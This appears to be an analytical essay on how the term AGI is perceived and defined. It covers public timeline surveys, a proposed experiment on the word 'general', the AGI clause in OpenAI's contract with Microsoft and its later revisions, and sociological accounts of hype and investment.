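*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports the 2021 and 2023 results of the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, which uses representative samples of American adults. In 2023, respondents guessed how many years away several kinds of AI were. Their median answers were two years for AGI and five years each for human-level AI, superintelligence and sentient AI. AI researchers surveyed that year put human-level AI about two decades later than the public did.

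The public's median dates leave out everyone who answered "never", so they are earlier than the medians for the public as a whole would be. If 30 per cent of people had said "never", for example, the median for the whole sample would be the date by which 71 per cent of those who gave a date expected AGI.

The answers are also hard to reconcile. Many definitions make AGI and human-level AI nearly the same thing, yet people expected AGI three years earlier. They expected superintelligence in the same year as human-level AI, though it should probably come later if it means something far beyond human ability. Many respondents may have been reacting to unfamiliar phrases rather than forecasting separate events. The two-year estimate for AGI pointed to 2025, and that year ended without any agreement that AGI had arrived.

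Asking people what AI is like avoids technical terms. *From tools to thieves* (2025) sorted Americans' metaphors for AI into 20 common types. About 8 per cent of the answers compared AI to a science-fiction robot and 7 per cent to a piece of software. Some 4 per cent compared it to a child that still has to learn, another 4 per cent to a distorted mirror, and 2 per cent to an animal such as a dog in training. Only 3 per cent compared it to a professor who "always has the answer", the metaphor closest to a general problem solver.

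These comparisons imply different guesses about what a system can do. Someone who thinks of AI as a professor has a reason to trust it with a subject she has never tested it on, while someone who thinks of it as a child would expect to have to teach it first. But people may choose a comparison to fit what they have already seen AI do, so the survey can't show that the comparison shapes their expectations.

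### A test of the word "general"

None of these experiments varied the word "general" or the claim that a system "can solve any problem". Langer's ten terms named kinds of technology, and the placebo studies described help with a single task. A direct test could combine these two approaches with the method Vafa and his coauthors used.

Researchers would show all participants the same answers from one real model, but would randomly assign each person one of four descriptions of it: "an AI system", "a general AI system", "an AI system that can solve any problem", or "an AI system for writing and translation". Participants would estimate the model's chances of succeeding at a range of tasks, both before and after seeing it get something right or wrong, and would win money for accurate estimates.

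The range of tasks matters because it helps distinguish two possible effects of the word "general". If the word simply impresses people, their estimates should rise for every task, including those they have just watched the model do. If it makes them generalise more widely, seeing a correct translation should raise their estimate for tax advice more than it does in the group that read only "an AI system".

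A higher estimate could be right. If "general" accurately describes the model, people should take it into account. The researchers would therefore have to compare each estimate with the model's performance and ask participants what they took the word to mean.

The groups would also have to be much larger than Langer's. Researchers would need about 175 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which is roughly the size of the difference in the second word-puzzle experiment. They would need nearly 1,600 per group to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1.

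To test whether the word affects people's timelines, the researchers could end by asking everyone when they expect one precisely defined milestone, such as a machine that can do any office job after a month's training. Every group would get the same definition, so a consistent difference in their dates would have to come from the description they read at the start.

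## AGI in OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft

From 2019 until at least early 2026, valuable rights under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The two companies therefore had to agree on what the term meant and who could declare that OpenAI had built AGI.

### What OpenAI set out to build

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

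The charter defines AGI by the breadth of work a system can do. A system could meet this definition without being a fast learner, as long as it had already learned to do the work. The definition is also looser than HLMI, the milestone in the AI Impacts surveys, because "most" leaves room for work that machines can't do, and the machines don't have to be cheaper than people. But the charter doesn't specify how to measure "most". If office work made up 60 per cent of wages and 40 per cent of hours, a system that could do all of it, but no other work, would be AGI when measured by wages but not by hours.

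OpenAI has also used other definitions. Its July 2019 announcement of its partnership with Microsoft defined an AGI as a system that can master a field to world-expert level, and master more fields than any one person. A system that did most jobs slightly better than the usual employee would meet the charter's definition but not this one. A 2024 copy of OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". OpenAI's *Counterclaims* (2025), filed in a lawsuit, described it as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans". Read literally, that would include a chess program.

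In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI also presented AGI as a means of solving other problems. It wanted AGI to work with people on "currently intractable" problems, such as climate change and affordable health care, and Microsoft (2019) repeated this in its press release.

In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Hassabis's October 2026 forecast of AGI in two to three years is close to meeting this condition, but OpenAI would still have to agree with the forecast and accept Google DeepMind as value-aligned and safety-conscious.

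### The clause and the profit threshold

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI would rent its computing power from Microsoft's Azure service. To cover its costs, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, but the deal would not include AGI itself.

The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accuses the company of abandoning its non-profit mission. According to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is almost the charter's wording, but the contract requires a single system to do most of this work, while a large collection of specialised programs might count as the "systems" in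 the charter.

OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that AGI had been achieved, according to the Seattle technology news site GeekWire. *General artificial intelligence*, from heise online, cites a *New York Times* report based on anonymous sources. It describes a wider loss of access and says the clause was meant to keep Microsoft from misusing AGI. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" fits GeekWire's narrower account better.

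*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine, who imagined the clause working as intended. In his story, OpenAI pays its investors their limited return, says "bye", and solves all of humanity's problems, after which nobody needs any Microsoft products. The joke takes the instrumental claim literally, and an investor who believed that claim would have been paying for a machine it would lose as soon as the machine worked.

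In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had added a financial test for AGI in 2023. The report relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors, and the companies had not disclosed the agreement. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

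Other outlets simplified this. Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* refers to systems "generating" the money, but the quoted passage requires only the ability to generate it, and the amount is a total, not a yearly profit. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the threshold as an addition to the older definition, so a system would also have had to outperform people at most work.

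Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. If a competitor offered an equally capable system at half the price, OpenAI's profits would fall even though its system had not changed. The profit threshold made more sense as protection for investors. OpenAI expected no annual profit before 2029, so its board would have found it hard to declare AGI early and leave Microsoft with nothing.

The threshold may also have been rising. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, discussed at the trial, set a target return of 92 billion dollars on 13 billion invested. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI* reports that this target was to grow by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would double it in under four years. If the definition of AGI followed the same entitlement, AGI would have become harder to reach every year for financial rather than technical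 reasons.

### A panel, then fixed dates

The companies revised the agreement on 28 October 2025. Under the terms in OpenAI's October 2025 statement, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The statement does not name the panel's members or explain how the companies would choose them and what test they would use. Six months later the companies changed the terms again, as set out in OpenAI's statement of 27 April 2026:

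| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | until 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | until 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | until the panel verifies AGI | until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever is first | not mentioned |
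| Sale of OpenAI's models to software developers | only through Azure until AGI | through any cloud provider |

The 2025 terms removed Microsoft's largest risk, because it would keep its access to models after AGI. They also gave OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI, because it could have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once an expert panel agreed. That share was 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report on the 2026 deal. On revenue of 20 billion dollars, that comes to 4 billion a year. Microsoft had the opposite interest, and the panel would have had to decide between them using a definition of AGI that doesn't say how to count "most".

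As late as 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. The April statement does not use the term. Willison concluded that the clause was dead "as far as I can tell", and The Verge agreed. That is a safe conclusion for the payments and the exclusive licence, which no longer depend on AGI. It is less clear whether a panel could still end Microsoft's research rights before 2030, because the companies did not mention those rights.

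The people who signed these agreements had also grown impatient with the term AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before his company agreed to the panel. He and OpenAI's chief scientist said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would define what that meant when the time came. Unlike AGI in the charter, this goal has a date, but waiting until then to define it would make it easier to claim success.

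The term "AGI" has also become less common in OpenAI's statements of principle. It appears twelve times in the charter but only twice in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a longer text published the day before the April agreement. Altman still promises widespread flourishing and "truly general AI", so he has moved away from the abbreviation more than from the claim.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

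Sociologists have studied promises like OpenAI's for decades. In his 1993 doctoral thesis, Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, described how promises about a technology turn into requirements. Someone says that a technology will be able to do something important, and others find this plausible and put it on their agendas. Once enough of them have done so, a company or government that ignores the technology seems to be falling behind, and the people who made the promise have to show progress to keep their support. Both pressures arise before anyone has shown that the technology will work.

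In 2006 Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente reviewed the research on this subject, known as the sociology of expectations. They treated expectations as *performative*, meaning that expectations help shape the future they describe. A forecast that a technology will matter brings it money and staff, which make the forecast more likely to come true.

Documents from Musk's lawsuit, more than 200 of which GeekWire read, show how Microsoft came to act on OpenAI's promise, though Musk's side had selected many of them to support his case. In 2017 Microsoft declined to supply computing power for an OpenAI project because it would cost too much. Early in 2018 Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI" on a visit to OpenAI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating the company as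 a source of interchangeable chips.

By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind. He emailed Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that he had become "very, very worried" after examining how far ahead Google was in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. This is close to the step at which van Lente's option becomes a requirement. But Scott was worried about a gap that already existed, and he does not mention AGI in the passages GeekWire quotes.

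In 2019, OpenAI said that building a product would mean "changing our focus." By 2022, its most-cited internal goal was 100 million dollars in revenue, according to testimony from Mira Murati, one of its executives. Altman had told staff that Microsoft needed to see that revenue before making its next investment, of up to 10 billion dollars.

A promise to solve problems in general is hard to prove wrong. Simon's chess prediction failed on a known day in 1967 because he had named both the task and the number of years. OpenAI and Microsoft's hope that AGI would help with intractable problems had no deadline, and climate change and health care were only examples. If AGI didn't help with the climate, its supporters could point to medicine, and if it had cured nothing by 2035, they could say it needed more time. Lighthill, whose report preceded a long decline in British support for AI, could compare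 forecasts with results only because some of the forecasts had dates.

### "Deep hype"

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) takes this argument further in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. He defines *deep hype* as a long-lasting pattern of excessive promises about the transformation of civilisation, set so far in an undefined future that nobody can check them now. Ordinary hype, by contrast, surrounds a particular product or breakthrough and soon fades. He finds nine kinds of uncertainty in talk about AGI, including what it is, when it will come, what it will be used for and how it will make money. In his view, this uncertainty keeps investors interested because each of them can imagine a different success.

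He based this on "a series of statements and documents" from leading figures in AGI, but gives no rule for choosing them, and he used ChatGPT to help find some of his sources. His quotations therefore show that such statements exist, but not how common they are or whether the same people more often said something less striking. He also wrongly places a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after a Senate hearing at which Altman testified. The hearing was in May, nearly eight weeks after the letter.

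The Microsoft agreement supports part of Belsunces Gonçalves's account. OpenAI changed its definition of AGI several times and still attracted billions of dollars, and he is right that no agreed business plan for AGI existed in 2019.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a profit threshold, then a panel, and then took AGI out of the main commercial terms. Microsoft, the investor with the most to lose, kept bargaining for terms that a court or an accountant could check. If vagueness attracted investors, Microsoft should have been content to leave the meaning of AGI vague. Belsunces Gonçalves could answer that vague promises bring in the money and lawyers protect it afterwards. This is plausible, but then deep hype explains only how the money was raised.

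His theory is also hard to test, because it can explain almost anything an executive might say about AGI. He counts early dates for AGI as a way to create urgency and late ones as a way to avoid accountability. He treats both promises of abundance and warnings of extinction as hype.

### Disagreement about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) explain the dispute without assuming that anyone is exaggerating. They divide participants into *transformationalists*, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and *skeptics*, who doubt it. They argue that the two camps disagree mainly about the course of technological change. In their view, technical knowledge can't settle three of the questions between the camps: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technological progress will keep accelerating.

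Their best example is a long quarrel between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. A new technology often follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it reaches its limits. Kurzweil thinks each technology is replaced by one with a steeper curve, so progress as a whole accelerates. Modis thinks progress as a whole will level off too. Data from the rising part of the curve fit both views. Modis's method has also failed on a simpler question. Based on growth in the early 2000s, he expected internet use to level off at around 72 per cent of people, but it has reached about 92 per cent in the United States and is still rising.

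The contract made Fisher and Severini's question about recognising intelligence a practical one. The companies needed a panel because nobody could say in advance what would count as AGI. Fisher and Severini's analysis also explains some of the pressure to invest. They describe an argument, which they trace to the computer scientist Vernor Vinge, that people will race to build superintelligent machines because the first to succeed would gain so much. Anyone who believes this has a reason to join the race, and joining speeds it up.

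The discussions inside Microsoft were less philosophical. According to Nadella's testimony, Bill Gates wanted the company to develop its own AI instead of betting so heavily on OpenAI. Nadella and Scott thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than other approaches. Both sides seem to have assumed that AI would be important. They disagreed about who should build it and which research to back, and evidence could settle at least the second question within a few years.

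### Whether the money followed results

A simpler explanation is that investors backed OpenAI because of what its systems could do and how much customers would pay for them. Microsoft had heard the same talk of AGI in 2018 and was not persuaded. In 2019 its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make most of its money from the partnership by selling OpenAI computing power. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had 100 million users within two months, and OpenAI's revenue rose quickly after that.

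The available figures differ in quality, and none of them is audited:

| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2023 | $2 billion | reported by GeekWire |
| Revenue, 2024 | $4 billion | company projection, reported in the press |
| Loss, 2024 | about $5 billion | estimate, reported in the press |
| Revenue, 2025 | more than $20 billion | reported by GeekWire |
| Computing from Microsoft | $250 billion | contract announced in October 2025 |
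| Computing from Amazon, over seven years | $38 billion | contract signed in November 2025 |
| Computing from Oracle | $300 billion | reported in the press |

The Oracle figure comes from HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. Altman gave no revenue figure for 2026 in "Our principles", but he acknowledged that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looked weird. He explained the purchases by a "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity".

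The three computing deals total 588 billion dollars, about 29 times the revenue OpenAI reported for 2025. Revenue had grown more than threefold a year since 2023. If it tripled every year from 20 billion, it would total 780 billion for 2026 to 2028, which is more than the deals, although OpenAI would also have other costs. If it stayed at 20 billion, the deals would take all of OpenAI's revenue for 29 years. Whether OpenAI can pay for the deals therefore depends on Fisher and Severini's question of whether growth will continue, which can't be determined from past revenue.

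Revenue also can't explain the earliest investments. In 2019 OpenAI had no product to sell. Microsoft invested 10 billion dollars in January 2023, but talks about that investment began the previous summer, before ChatGPT existed, when OpenAI was trying to reach 100 million dollars in sales. Microsoft must have invested because of what it expected from OpenAI later, but it could have expected OpenAI to sell a lot of useful software without expecting AGI. Nadella told the court that the return could just as well have been "zero" or "negative".

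The order of events would help show whether investors respond to capability or to the promise of AGI. Researchers could list every large investment in AI companies since 2018, with the dates of test results, sales figures and forecasts of AGI by company leaders. If investors respond to capability, new investment should follow results like Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, even when nobody mentions AGI. If they respond to the promise, investment should also follow bold forecasts in months without new results. Companies often publish results and forecasts together, especially when raising money, so the most useful cases would be those with only one of the two.

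One could also compare companies that promise AGI with companies that have similar products and sales but make no such promise. If those promising AGI are worth much more, the promise may be raising their value, though investors might think that the more ambitious companies have better researchers.

The most direct evidence would be the calculations investors made before they paid. The January 2023 memo projected a return of $92 billion, and somebody at Microsoft presumably estimated where the money would come from. If subscriptions and cloud services were enough to reach that figure, Microsoft could have invested without believing in AGI. If reaching it required a system that could do most paid work, Microsoft was partly paying for the promise in the charter.
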